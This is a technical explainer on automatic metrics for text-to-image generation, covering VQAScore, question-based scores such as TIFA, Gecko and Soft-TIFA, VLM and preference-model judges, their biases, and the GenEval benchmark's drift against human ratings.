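
VQAScore puts the entire prompt into a single question: Does this figure show "three red apples to the left of a blue cup"? Please answer yes or no. The score is

VQAScore = P("Yes" given the image and the question)

VQAScore needs no question writer or list of expected answers. It can also distinguish between images that would get the same yes-or-no answer. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.45 for one image and 0.10 for another, the VLM would probably answer "no" for both, but VQAScore ranks the first one higher.

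VQAScore works with any VLM whose answer probabilities are available. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* also introduced a model trained for the purpose, CLIP-FlanT5. In LLaVA-1.5, the image vectors come before the question and can't draw on anything after them, so the question can't influence how the language model processes the image. CLIP-FlanT5 follows LLaVA-1.5's training recipe but uses FlanT5, one of BLIP-2's language models, in which the image and the question can influence each other. On Winoground, which tests models on pairs of images and reworded captions, CLIP-FlanT5 had a group score of 46.0, compared with 29.8 for LLaVA-1.5.

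The wording of the question matters more for some models than for others. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* reports results for 16 versions of the question. CLIP-FlanT5's group score ranged only from 40.8 to 46.5, while LLaVA-1.5's ranged from 18.2 to 35.0. Asking CLIP-FlanT5 for "correct or wrong" and using the probability of "correct" lowered its score to 18.0. An operator who changes the model or the wording should therefore retest the check.

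### VQAScore on GenAI-Bench

The same project produced GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts from graphic designers who use image generators in their work. About half involve only objects, attributes, scenes and relations. The rest also involve counting, comparison, negation, statements about every member of a group, or telling similar objects apart, as in a prompt with one cat on a table and another under it. Three people rated each image from 1 to 5, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72.

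In *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues compared several automatic scores with people's ratings of images from six generators. Pairwise accuracy is the share of image pairs on which a score matches people's judgment of which image is better, or that the two are tied. DSG used the same VQA model as VQAScore. PickScore is a version of CLIP trained on people's choices between images.

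| Method | Pairwise accuracy | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 63.1% | 0.460 |
| PickScore | 57.7% | 0.366 |
| BLIP-2's match score | 55.1% | 0.250 |
| DSG | 54.2% | 0.325 |
| CLIPScore | 51.9% | 0.193 |

VQAScore was clearly the best of these, but it still disagreed with people on more than a third of the pairs. When Li and colleagues examined such cases by hand, they found that VQAScore miscounted when there were many objects, overlooked small details and misread ambiguous wording, for example by taking "two shoes" to mean two pairs.

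### Gecko: better questions and graded answers

Wiles and colleagues kept separate questions but tried to remove TIFA's main weaknesses. Their method, Gecko, makes three changes.

To avoid gaps, a language model first numbers the words in the prompt that a picture could show, as in "A {1}[red colored] {2}[dog]", and then writes a question for each number. To remove invented questions, another model estimates whether each question and its answer follow from the prompt, and Gecko discards those with a very low score. The last change replaces right-or-wrong marking with

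Gecko = (1/N) × Σ [s(expected answer) / Σ s(all candidate answers)]

where s is the VQA model's score for an answer. (The paper calls s a negative log likelihood, but the formula rewards right answers only if s rises with their probability.) Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.48 and "no" 0.12, with the rest spread over other wordings. If "yes" is right, the question earns 0.48/0.60 = 0.80. TIFA would award a full point, as it would if "yes" had only just beaten "no".

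Wiles and colleagues added the changes to TIFA one at a time, using prompts from existing collections. The Pearson correlation with people's graded ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.34 with better coverage, to 0.42 with graded answers and to 0.51 with the filter. The size of each gain may depend on the order in which the changes were added, but the last gain suggests that many of the original questions lowered the correlation. On TIFA's own 160 prompts, with all three methods using the same language model and VQA model, the Spearman correlation was 0.43 for TIFA, 0.57 for DSG and 0.64 for Gecko.

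### Soft-TIFA: a template for every atom

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) combined TIFA's separate questions with VQAScore's probabilities. They built 800 prompts by filling a template with counts, attributes, objects and relations ("atoms"). Because they knew each word's role, they could also write the questions from templates, with exactly one per atom. Their score, Soft-TIFA, is the mean probability that the VQA model gives to the expected answers.

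Suppose the prompt is "three red apples and a blue cup", which they count as five atoms, and the picture shows only two apples. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Question | Expected answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Are there any apples in the image? | yes | 0.98 |
| Are there any cups in the image? | yes | 0.95 |
| What colour are the apples? | red | 0.97 |
| What colour is the cup? | blue | 0.90 |
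| How many apples are in the image? | three | 0.20 |

If "two" is the most probable answer to the last question, right-or-wrong marking and the two kinds of mean give:

TIFA = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.80

arithmetic mean = (0.98 + 0.95 + 0.97 + 0.90 + 0.20)/5 = 0.80

geometric mean = (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.20)^(1/5) ≈ 0.70

The arithmetic mean is suited to measuring how many requested details a generator gets right. To judge whether an image satisfies the whole prompt, the geometric mean is more suitable because one very low probability pulls it down sharply. If the probability of "three" were 0.001, the arithmetic mean would be 0.76 and the geometric mean 0.24. In a real example from Kamath and colleagues, the generator Flux got both counts wrong for the prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". The arithmetic mean over the seven atoms was 0.71 and the geometric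 mean 0.01.

If the five answers were independent, the probability that everything is right would be the product of their probabilities, 0.16. The geometric mean is the fifth root of that product. Taking the root makes prompts of different lengths comparable but also raises the number, so a pass mark of 0.5 would accept the two-apple picture. An operator needs labelled images to choose a sensible pass mark. The average geometric mean is also higher than the share of fully correct images. For images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it was 44.6%, while people found only 31.0% of the images entirely correct. The arithmetic mean was 82.8%, close to the 84.4% of atoms that people marked as correct.

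Kamath and colleagues measured how well each method separated entirely correct images from the others. The table gives the AUROC in percent, with four different VLMs answering the questions.

| Answering model | TIFA | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA, arithmetic | Soft-TIFA, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.6 | 92.4 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.0 | 88.1 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 89.8 | 87.0 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
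| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 91.2 | 88.4 | 90.6 |

With Qwen3-VL, most of Soft-TIFA's lead over VQAScore came from images generated from longer, rewritten prompts, where it scored 94.4 against 90.5. On images generated from the original prompts, the scores were 94.2 and 93.5. With GPT-4o, VQAScore was slightly ahead, though Kamath and colleagues say it is unclear exactly what probabilities that model returns. Soft-TIFA held up better on generators newer than the answering model.

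The way the human labels were made may have favored Soft-TIFA. One person ticked off the atoms of each image, and the image counted as correct only if every atom was ticked. Soft-TIFA's geometric mean is similarly strict, because one low atom score pulls down the score for the whole image. People judging each image as a whole might have forgiven a small fault, and VQAScore could then have come closer to matching their labels.

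### Does splitting a prompt produce nonsense?

*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* argues against splitting prompts into questions. One of its examples is the Winoground caption "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily". DSG's questions include "Is the someone happy?", "Is there another person?" and "Is there a phone?". All three could get a "yes" for a picture with the moods swapped, so they don't test which person is happy and which is angry. In another caption, all the paper airplanes but one fly on a curved path. DSG asks whether there is one paper airplane, so a correct picture of several could fail.

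Bad questions don't explain the whole difference, though. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* also separates the effect of splitting from the effect of using probabilities, with CLIP-FlanT5 answering in every case. These are the Winoground group scores:

| Questions | Counting the model's answers | Using the probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| DSG's separate questions | 9.8 | 28.3 |
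| One question with the whole caption | 15.3 | 46.0 |

Using probabilities raised scores more than keeping the question whole did, partly because plain answers often produce ties, which count as failures on Winoground. Splitting the question into separate ones also lowered scores on these captions, by 5.5 points in one column and 17.7 in the other.

Kamath and colleagues respond by writing the questions from templates. This ensures that the questions cover the prompt and make sense, but it works only for prompts that were themselves built from templates, not for prompts that users type. *GenEval 2* builds its prompts from 40 objects, 18 attributes, nine relations and the numbers from two to seven. The results don't contradict each other, because splitting the prompt loses on Winoground, where much of the meaning depends on how the parts fit together, and wins on *GenEval 2*, where each prompt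 is a list of parts by design.

The two methods perform more similarly on prompts between these extremes. Wiles and colleagues ran both Gecko and VQAScore with Google's Gemini Flash on two sets of about 1,000 prompts each. Gecko's Spearman correlation with graded ratings was slightly higher on both sets, at 0.58 against 0.54 on the first and 0.59 against 0.57 on the second. In choosing the better of two images, VQAScore was more accurate on the first set (73.1% to 72.2%) and Gecko on the second (78.8% to 76.5%). Splitting such prompts into carefully filtered questions therefore loses little accuracy, and it shows which part of the prompt the image doesn't match.

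Question writers can still get negation wrong. For the prompt "A bridge with no cars on it", one of DSG's questions was whether there were cars, and the expected answer was "yes". Images from all four generators scored 0.25 on DSG, although people who judged the prompt word by word had given every image full marks. People who answered DSG's questions themselves also arrived at low scores, between 0.5 and 0.67, so a better VQA model would not fix the problem.

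*DEPICT* (2026) offers a promising solution in which a VLM answers each yes/no question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt. The score depends on whether the answers agree. "Are there cars?" should then get "no" both times, which counts as a match. The method also adds VQAScore's question about the whole prompt, which may catch a swapped relation that the separate questions miss.

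Current systems still split users' prompts, but with much stronger language models. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) uses Gemini 3 Pro to write about 18 questions for each real user prompt. For a fixed set of prompts, it's worth having a person correct the questions once, since every later test will use them. A public service can't have a person check the questions for each new request, so it needs an automatic filter like TIFA's or Gecko's, and the whole-prompt question as a second check.

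### When several answers fail together

Averaging works best when errors are independent, but answers about one image often go wrong for the same reason. Suppose a picture matches the apple prompt perfectly, but the VQA model misses a small, pale cup. Under DSG's rule, the wrong answer to question 2 also fails questions 5 and 6, and the score drops from 1 to 0.50. The rule is correct when the cup is really missing, but here it triples the score loss from a single mistake. *SVGFaith*'s gradual version reduces this penalty when the model is unsure about the cup.

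Asking a second question about the same fault adds little protection against the model's mistakes. If the prompt asks for three apples and the image shows two, a model that miscounts them as three will probably answer "yes" to "Are there three apples?" and "three" to "How many apples are there?". TIFA would count both answers as right. The bias toward answering "yes" also affects many answers at once, and DSG counts "yes" as the right answer to every question.

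Correlation between errors matters most if an image has to pass every question. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time about the details of correct images, and each prompt has 18 questions. If the errors are independent, only 0.95^18, or 40%, of correct images pass. If the errors all fall on the same images, 95% pass. The real figure lies between these, so an operator has to measure the rate of false blocks on whole images and can't work it out from the accuracy on single questions.

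To save time, many systems send all the questions to the model at once, so an early answer could influence later ones. *Arena-T2I Hard* compared this with asking them separately, using 1,810 questions about 100 images. The answers matched 93.8% of the time, and the scores were closely correlated. That agreement is good enough for comparing generators. But for a single image with 18 questions, about one answer changes on average, which can reverse the verdict if every answer has to be right.

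### What yes and no leave out

A "no" to "Are there three apples?" doesn't show whether there are two apples or nine. An open question keeps that information, but limiting the answers to a list can lose it. TIFA's question about the dogs offers only the numbers from 1 to 4, so none of the choices is right for a picture of nine dogs. People who answered TIFA's multiple-choice questions could also choose "None of the above", but the benchmark's VQA models didn't have that option.

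Some details are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. An apple may be orange-red, or only two of the three apples may be red. The instructions in *DEPICT* tell the model to answer "yes" if the image clearly satisfies the question and "no" if it clearly doesn't, but they don't cover cases in between. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* allows a third answer, "irrelevant", for questions that don't apply, but this doesn't help with borderline colours.

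Probabilities only partly solve this problem. A probability of 0.5 for "Are the apples red?" could mean that they are orange-red, that only some are red or that the model can't detect them reliably. Very small probabilities also have a large effect on the geometric mean. Suppose two pictures each show the wrong number of apples, and the model gives the four other atoms a probability of 1 in both. If it gives "three" a probability of 0.001 for one picture and 0.00000001 for the other, their scores are 0.25 and 0.025, even though both pictures have the same kind of fault.

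Soft-TIFA is particularly weak at judging verbs. On prompts with "chasing", "playing with" or "jumping over", people accepted the action in 65.0% of cases, while Soft-TIFA's average was 31.4%. It's often hard to tell from a still picture whether a dog is chasing a cat or just running behind it, and the VQA model was much stricter than people in these cases. A generator that depicts actions well would therefore score too low, even though every question came from a sound template.

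Questions based on the prompt also miss flaws they don't ask about. The instructions for writing questions in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* forbid any question about things that the prompt doesn't mention or imply. This prevents invented requirements, but if the prompt asks for three apples and a blue cup, an image that shows them alongside a hand with six fingers could pass every question.

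## Asking a model to score an image or choose between two

A model that scores a whole image or picks the better of two can detect faults that no question about the prompt would cover. The broader task also leaves more room for the model's own biases to affect the result.

### Two kinds of judge

One kind of judge is a general VLM with written instructions. In VIEScore (2024), an early example, the VLM scores an image and explains the score in words. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises these methods for applying the same fixed criteria to every prompt. It points out that a realistic prompt calls for physical plausibility and a creative one for novelty.

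The instructions usually take one of three forms. For a single score, the VLM receives the prompt and one image and returns a number, often from 1 to 5. For a pairwise choice, it receives two images made from the same prompt and names the better one. For reference-guided scoring, it receives the prompt, the image to be scored and a correct image for that prompt, and rates the first image against the second. The instructions can also require a separate verdict on each of several axes, such as completeness and image quality.

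The other kind of judge is a preference model, which learns from people's choices between images. Well-known examples are ImageReward, PickScore, HPS (short for Human Preference Score) and UnifiedReward. The second version of HPS is based on CLIP, like PickScore, while the third version starts from a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL. A typical preference model returns a single number r for each image. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability:

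P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the correct apple picture scores 1.2 and the picture with only two apples scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the probability that people prefer the correct picture is 1/(1 + 0.449) = 0.69. As with CycleReward, training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the preferred image. *BaseReward* (2025) gives the general form of this loss. The loss is 0.37 if people chose the correct picture and 1.17 if they chose the other one, in which case training changes the scores more.

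The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so it would still be 0.69 if both were 10 points higher. Training compares images made from the same prompt, so the model could add a different constant for every prompt without increasing its loss. A score of 1.2 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a pass mark that works for apples may not work for portraits. Preference models are better suited to choosing among several images for one prompt than to accepting or rejecting a single image.

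Training on preferences can also push scores to extremes. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that writes its own criteria for each image, checks them one by one and then gives a score. When they rewarded it with a Bradley–Terry formula, its scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale, because a larger gap between two images' scores always increased the reward, even if the order was already right. In the apple example, widening the gap from 0.8 to 3 would raise the probability from 0.69 to 0.95. Extreme scores can still order two images correctly, but they no longer separate a slight fault from a severe one. Bai and colleagues solved this by giving no extra reward once the gap had reached a set margin.

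Kan and colleagues' judge, RubricRM, combines the two kinds. It is a VLM trained on human choices, and it writes a list of weighted criteria before scoring each image from 0 to 4 on each one. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for the number of apples, 0.3 for the colours and 0.2 for the position. The two-apple picture might get 1, 4 and 4, for a total of 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.5 out of 4. The list shows where the picture lost points, but Kan and colleagues warn against treating it as a guaranteed explanation of the decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the training examples with the human choice already in its instructions, so RubricRM learned from justifications of a known answer.

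### Images with one known error

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested general VLMs on deliberately added errors. Their benchmark, FOCUS, has more than 4,000 items, of which 1,726 test how well a model judges written answers about images and 2,363 test how well it judges generated images.

For the generated images, Khan and colleagues took 750 prompts from seven existing benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image made a picture for each prompt, and people checked its quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote an instruction for adding one error, and Gemini 3 Pro Image followed it to edit the picture. People reviewed every edit and classed 1,844 as real errors and 519 as harmless, meaning the edited picture still fits the prompt and deserves the same score.

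The errors are of 21 types in four groups:

- visual fidelity, such as a wrong object, colour or position
- scene coherence, such as an unfinished background or a clash of styles
- physical plausibility, such as a shadow that points towards the light
- text rendering, such as "COEFEE" on a shop sign

Four VLMs judged the images at their highest reasoning settings. The table shows the percentage of errors they missed. With single scores, a miss means the original and the faulty image got the same score. In a pairwise choice, it means the judge did not pick the original. With a reference, it means the faulty image got a perfect score.

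| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, plain | 46.2 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| Single scores on named axes | 33.0 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 46.5 |
| Pairwise choice, plain | 31.5 | 31.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| Pairwise choice on named axes | 17.7 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 25.9 |
| Score with a reference image | 21.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 27.8 |

When asked for a plain single score, the judges missed about half of the errors. Adding a general description of what each score means made little difference, and they still missed between 46% and 56%. Naming the axes helped much more. Of these five methods, every judge missed the fewest errors when choosing between two images along named axes.

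Errors of physical plausibility were the hardest to find, whether the model scored one image or chose between two. Errors of scene coherence were the easiest to find. Each object in a physically implausible image may look right, and the error is noticeable only when one considers how light falls or what a tool is for.

More reasoning did not reliably improve the judges' results. Khan and colleagues repeated their best single-score and pairwise methods at low, medium and high reasoning settings. For single scores, medium worked best, and at high the judges missed many errors. For pairwise choices, low or medium usually worked better than high. The judges also wrote a justification for each verdict, and some justifications mentioned an error that the verdict did not reflect. This happened mostly with single scores, but counting those cases as detections would have improved the results only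 slightly.

Reference-guided scoring missed fewer faults with a different reference. In the main test, the reference was the original from which the faulty image had been made, so the two were almost identical. When Khan and colleagues used another correct picture instead, Gemini's misses fell from 21.7% to 16.5% and Qwen's from 27.8% to 17.3%, both lower than the same judges' rates for pairwise choice on axes. The method requires a correct picture for every prompt, which a benchmark can include but a public service rarely has.

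Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest miss rate for generated images with each of these methods, but it also wrote the instructions for the errors, so it may have had an advantage with the kinds of errors that Gemini models describe well.

### How much comes from picking a side

A judge that always picks one of two images will be right half the time by luck. The harmless edits help show how much this matters, because the correct verdict for them is a tie. Khan and colleagues' instructions for pairwise choice included that option.

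The next table shows these results as the percentage of cases in which the verdict changed or the judge preferred one image. A perfect judge would have 100 in the two columns for real errors and 0 in the two for harmless edits.

| Judge | Plain single score changed, real error | Plain single score changed, harmless edit | Chose the original on axes, real error | Preferred one image on axes, harmless edit |
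|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.8 | 45.3 | 82.3 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.4 | 37.3 | 75.6 | 88.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.9 | 36.0 | 76.4 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45.2 | 31.7 | 74.1 | 81.0 |

Single scores changed only 9 to 14 percentage points more often for real errors than for harmless edits, so many of the apparent detections may have been reactions to a harmless difference or random variation in the score. In the pairwise test, the judges preferred one image in more than 80% of the harmless cases, and in 65–80% without named axes. A preference between two images is therefore not evidence that either has a fault.

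A rough calculation suggests that guessing could explain most of the improvement from pairwise choice. Gemini's plain single score stayed the same for 46.2% of the errors. If it had guessed in all of those cases and been right about the rest, it would have missed 23.1% of the errors. Its actual miss rate for pairwise choice on axes was 17.7%. For the other three judges, guessing would give about 27%, and the actual rates were 24–26%. The calculation probably overstates the effect of guessing, since the judges were allowed to call a tie. Khan and colleagues also presented each pair in both orders, and a guess may not come out the same way twice.

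Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GenArena*, tested how allowing ties affects a judge's accuracy. They gave the judge pairs of images in which people had found a clear winner. When the judge could call a tie, it did so for almost 40% of the pairs and picked the winner in 54.9%. When it had to choose, its accuracy rose 29 points to 83.9%. If its other verdicts stayed the same, random guessing on the former ties would have added about 19 of those points. The other 10 suggest that the judge had some useful information about images it had called equal, and that it was right on about three quarters of the former ties.

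When comparing two images, people call many more ties than VLMs do. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked people and three VLMs which of two generated images gave stronger evidence of a cultural value. Most people answered "about the same" for 30 of the 60 pairs, while most of the VLMs did so for only 5. In the 30 pairs where people preferred one image, the VLMs preferred the same one 22 times. Agreement with human reviewers was much higher when a VLM only had to say whether the value was present, with a kappa of 0.65, compared with 0.30 for the best judge of relative strength.

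False preferences between equally good images matter less when ranking generators than when deciding about a single image. A pairwise comparison also picks a winner when both images are wrong, for example when both show two apples instead of three. An operator who uses pairwise choice to decide about single images needs to offer the answer "both unacceptable", as Khan and colleagues did, and test how often the judge uses it correctly.

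### Agreement with people's choices

Unlike FOCUS, which uses errors created for the test, other benchmarks use ordinary output from image generators and count how often a judge picks the image that people prefer. For *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 pairs of images that generators such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX made from text prompts. Three professional annotators compared each pair.

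The pairs are deliberately difficult. Nine VLMs judged each pair in both orders, and Hu and colleagues removed the pair if at least 90% of the verdicts were the same. They also removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference. On the remaining pairs, annotators agreed 95.3% of the time. This filtering makes the judges' scores lower, and human agreement higher, than they would be on ordinary pairs.

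Gemini 3 Pro made the same choice as people in 74.4% of the pairs, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 70.5%, and GPT-4o, which many older benchmarks use as their judge, in 60.3%. The older preference models were not much better than guessing, at 54.0% for ImageReward and 54.7% for HPSv2. Hu and colleagues say one likely reason is that some preference models were trained on the output of much older generators.

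Kan and colleagues tested newer judges on the same benchmark and on an older collection of about 1,700 comparisons. This collection is also called GenAI-Bench but is separate from the set of designers' prompts with that name.

| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Older collection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8% | 65.8% |
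| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | 64.2% |
| RubricRM, 9 billion parameters | 72.0% | 74.1% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 69.2% | 73.4% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% | 70.9% |
| PickScore | 57.6% | 70.0% |

PickScore beat GPT-5.4 by almost six points on the older collection and lost to it by about ten on the newer one. A preference model's accuracy on old images is a poor predictor of its accuracy on new ones. The two best preference models in the table are also VLMs that adapt their criteria to the prompt, and they did well on both collections.

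Some of the judges' apparent mistakes were due to errors in the human labels. Three experts checked the older collection, and Kan and colleagues kept only the pairs on which all three agreed with the original label. On those pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose to 84.8% and GPT-5.4's to 74.2%. Part of this increase probably came from removing difficult pairs along with the mislabelled ones.

Judges are also less accurate when both images come from the same generator. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly in 79.7% of pairs from different generators and 70.4% of pairs from the same one. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. The same-generator figures are more relevant to a service that generates several images for one request and keeps the best.

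Asking the same judge repeatedly improves accuracy only slightly. When Hu and colleagues took the majority of nine verdicts, average accuracy across image generation and three other tasks rose by about one percentage point for the GPT and Gemini models and not at all for Qwen3-VL. Voting removes random errors, so most of the remaining errors must be systematic.

*MJ-Bench* (2024), which supplied some of the prompts for FOCUS, separates the reasons for preferring an image. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of preference models, its pairs cover alignment with the prompt, safety, image quality and social bias. This separation is useful because a judge that is good at recognising attractive images may be bad at recognising unsafe ones, and a single accuracy figure would not show this. *MJ-Bench* compares dedicated scoring models with open and closed VLMs.

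### From choices to a ranking

*GenArena* compares single scores with pairwise choices for the same judges on generated images. Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with people 49.1% of the time when it scored each image separately and 60.5% when it compared them. For InternVL3.5-8B, agreement rose from 50.7% to 61.9%. The single-score results are probably near 50% because many scores were tied, so part of the gain comes from making the model choose. A version of UnifiedReward, which is trained to score images, improved only from 64.2% to 67.0%.

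Pairwise choices were also more stable. Li and colleagues ran the same judge five times on the same images and measured how well its answers agreed across runs. On one benchmark, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for single scores and 0.86 for pairwise choices.

To turn many choices into a ranking, Li and colleagues used the Elo system from chess, which is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale:

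P(generator i beats generator j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − R(i))/400))

R is a generator's rating, and the ratings are set so that the formula fits the observed wins as closely as possible. In *GenArena*'s test of basic image editing, GPT Image 1.5 has a rating of 1,162 and Nano Banana has 1,056. The 106-point difference means GPT Image 1.5 should win about 65% of comparisons between the two.

For seven image-editing models, the Elo ranking from pairwise choices had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the ranking on LMArena, a public site where people vote on pairs of outputs. A ranking by single scores had a correlation of 0.36. However, Qwen3-VL-8B made the pairwise choices, while GPT-4.1 gave the single scores, several of which came from other papers. The difference in correlation therefore can't be attributed to the form of the question alone. Also, with only seven models, moving a few of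 them in a ranking changes the correlation a lot.

### Order, style and family

Order bias is a tendency to prefer an image because of its position. Hu and colleagues call it a common problem and describe it as a systematic preference for the first item in a pair. To guard against it, they present each pair in both orders and count both verdicts, so a judge that always picks the first image scores exactly 50%. Li and colleagues also present each pair in both orders, but they record a tie when the verdicts conflict, so the same judge would produce only ties. Both methods require twice as many model calls, but they let the operator measure order bias by counting how often the verdict changes when the images swap places.

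Style bias is harder to remove because it stays the same whichever image comes first. Khan and colleagues list visual style and eye-catching details among the known causes of bias in VLM judges, and they instructed their judges not to favour any style. The judges' plain single scores still changed for 32–45% of the harmless edits, so irrelevant details had some effect. Preference models have similar biases, such as the one towards bright colours that *Guidance Matters* describes.

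Hu and colleagues measured a related bias in how models judge answers to reasoning problems, where some answers included pictures as well as text. GPT-5 agreed with people 88.2% of the time when they preferred the answer with a picture, but only 38.9% of the time when they preferred the text-only answer. The gap was 17.9 points for Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge in that test. The experiment shows how strongly presentation can affect a verdict that should depend on content, though it didn't test the style of generated images.

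A judge might also favour images from its own developer's generator. Researchers have found that language models tend to prefer their own writing, but there is much less evidence for images. The rankings in *GenArena* allow a small check, and they don't show a consistent preference of this kind. GPT-4.1's scores put OpenAI's GPT Image 1 second among the seven editing models, while people put it fifth. But Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba, also ranked it higher than people did, in third place. Qwen3-VL put Alibaba's own Qwen-Image-Edit fourth, one place lower than people did, while GPT-4.1 put it first. These few results suggest that the two judges share some preferences that people don't have.

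Shared errors also make a judge from another family less useful, and they mean that agreement among several VLMs is not good evidence that they are right. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) had one VLM pick the best of 16 images and another check the result. The checking model passed many wrong images, possibly because both models were related to Qwen3. But a judge from a different family made the same kind of error when given the same questions, though a smaller one. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, pairs of VLMs agreed 74% of the time and pairs of people only 54%, yet the VLM majority had a kappa of only 0.15 with the human majority.

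### Newer judges and narrower questions

Stronger models have appeared since Khan and colleagues' test, so its error rates may overstate how often the best current judges err. But a newer model isn't always a better judge. On *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 74.4%, while GPT-5 scored 70.5% and the later GPT-5.4 scored 67.5%. Different research teams tested the older and newer models with different instructions, so small differences mean little, but these scores show no sign of rapid progress.

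The form of the question seems to matter more than the age of the judging model. *GenOlympiad* (2026) gave GPT-5.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same 365 narrow questions about generated images. Each pair of models gave the same verdict more than 96% of the time, although GPT-4.1 is much older than GPT-5.6. The automatic pass/fail verdicts matched people's in 95.3% of cases. On a set of 117 cases, the VLM agreed with people 68.4% of the time when it answered directly and 91.5% of the time with an added step called evidence grounding.

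Three other benchmarks from 2026 test generators that combine several reference images, and two of them use checklists:

- In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Doubao-1.8 each matched people on about 85% of 5,924 checklist decisions, and Qwen3-VL-32B on 80%.
- In *TRACE-Bench* (2026), four judges, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.4, matched people on 85.4–88.4% of checklist decisions.
- In *VIF-Bench* (2026), GPT-5's average scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, compared with 0.80 between people.

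The three best judges in *MDMR-Bench* had kappas between 0.62 and 0.64, which is good but far from perfect. The gap between judges is much smaller on checklists than on open preferences, so an operator who has to reject single images will probably gain more by replacing "How good is this image?" with a checklist than by switching to a newer judge.

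## How a checker loses its accuracy, and how to measure and correct its errors

Researchers usually measure a checker's agreement with people once, on images from the generators available at the time. The checker then stays in use for years while generators change. Benchmark drift is a fixed checker's loss of agreement with people on newer images. The best-documented case is GenEval, a 2023 benchmark that developers still use to report how well their generators follow prompts.

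### GenEval's detector and CLIP

GenEval has 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of a red bicycle", built from templates. They cover six tasks: one object, two objects, a count from two to four, a colour, a position, and two objects with different colours. All the objects belong to the 80 types labelled in COCO, because the checker uses Mask2Former, an object detector trained on COCO's photographs.

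The detector outlines every object it recognises with a confidence of at least 0.3. For counting, the threshold is 0.9, because the detector tends to report too many objects when several of one kind appear together. To check a position, a program compares the centres of the two objects' boxes and requires a minimum distance between them. To check a colour, the program crops the image to the object, fills the background with grey, and uses CLIP to find the best match from a list of colours. An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt. The score is the average pass rate over the six tasks, with four images per prompt.

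For *GenEval*, five people labelled each of 1,200 images. A third came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a third from the generator IF-XL, and a third were real pictures from the web. The procedure gave the same verdict as people 83% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five people agreed, the procedure matched them 91% of the time. Its known weak points were objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same type, and clip art.

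### The re-test in December 2025

Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. Each made one image for every prompt. Six also made an image from a longer rewrite of each prompt, because their developers had trained them with such rewriting. Three people judged every image, which gave 23,226 annotations. They answered separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so that a malformed dog would not count as a missing one. The table shows the percentage of images that passed.

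| Generator | GenEval, original prompts | People, original prompts | GenEval, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | | |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | | |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
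| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval's automatic score was within about 3 points of the human score for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. People ranked Gemini first, while GenEval ranked it behind Qwen-Image and Bagel.

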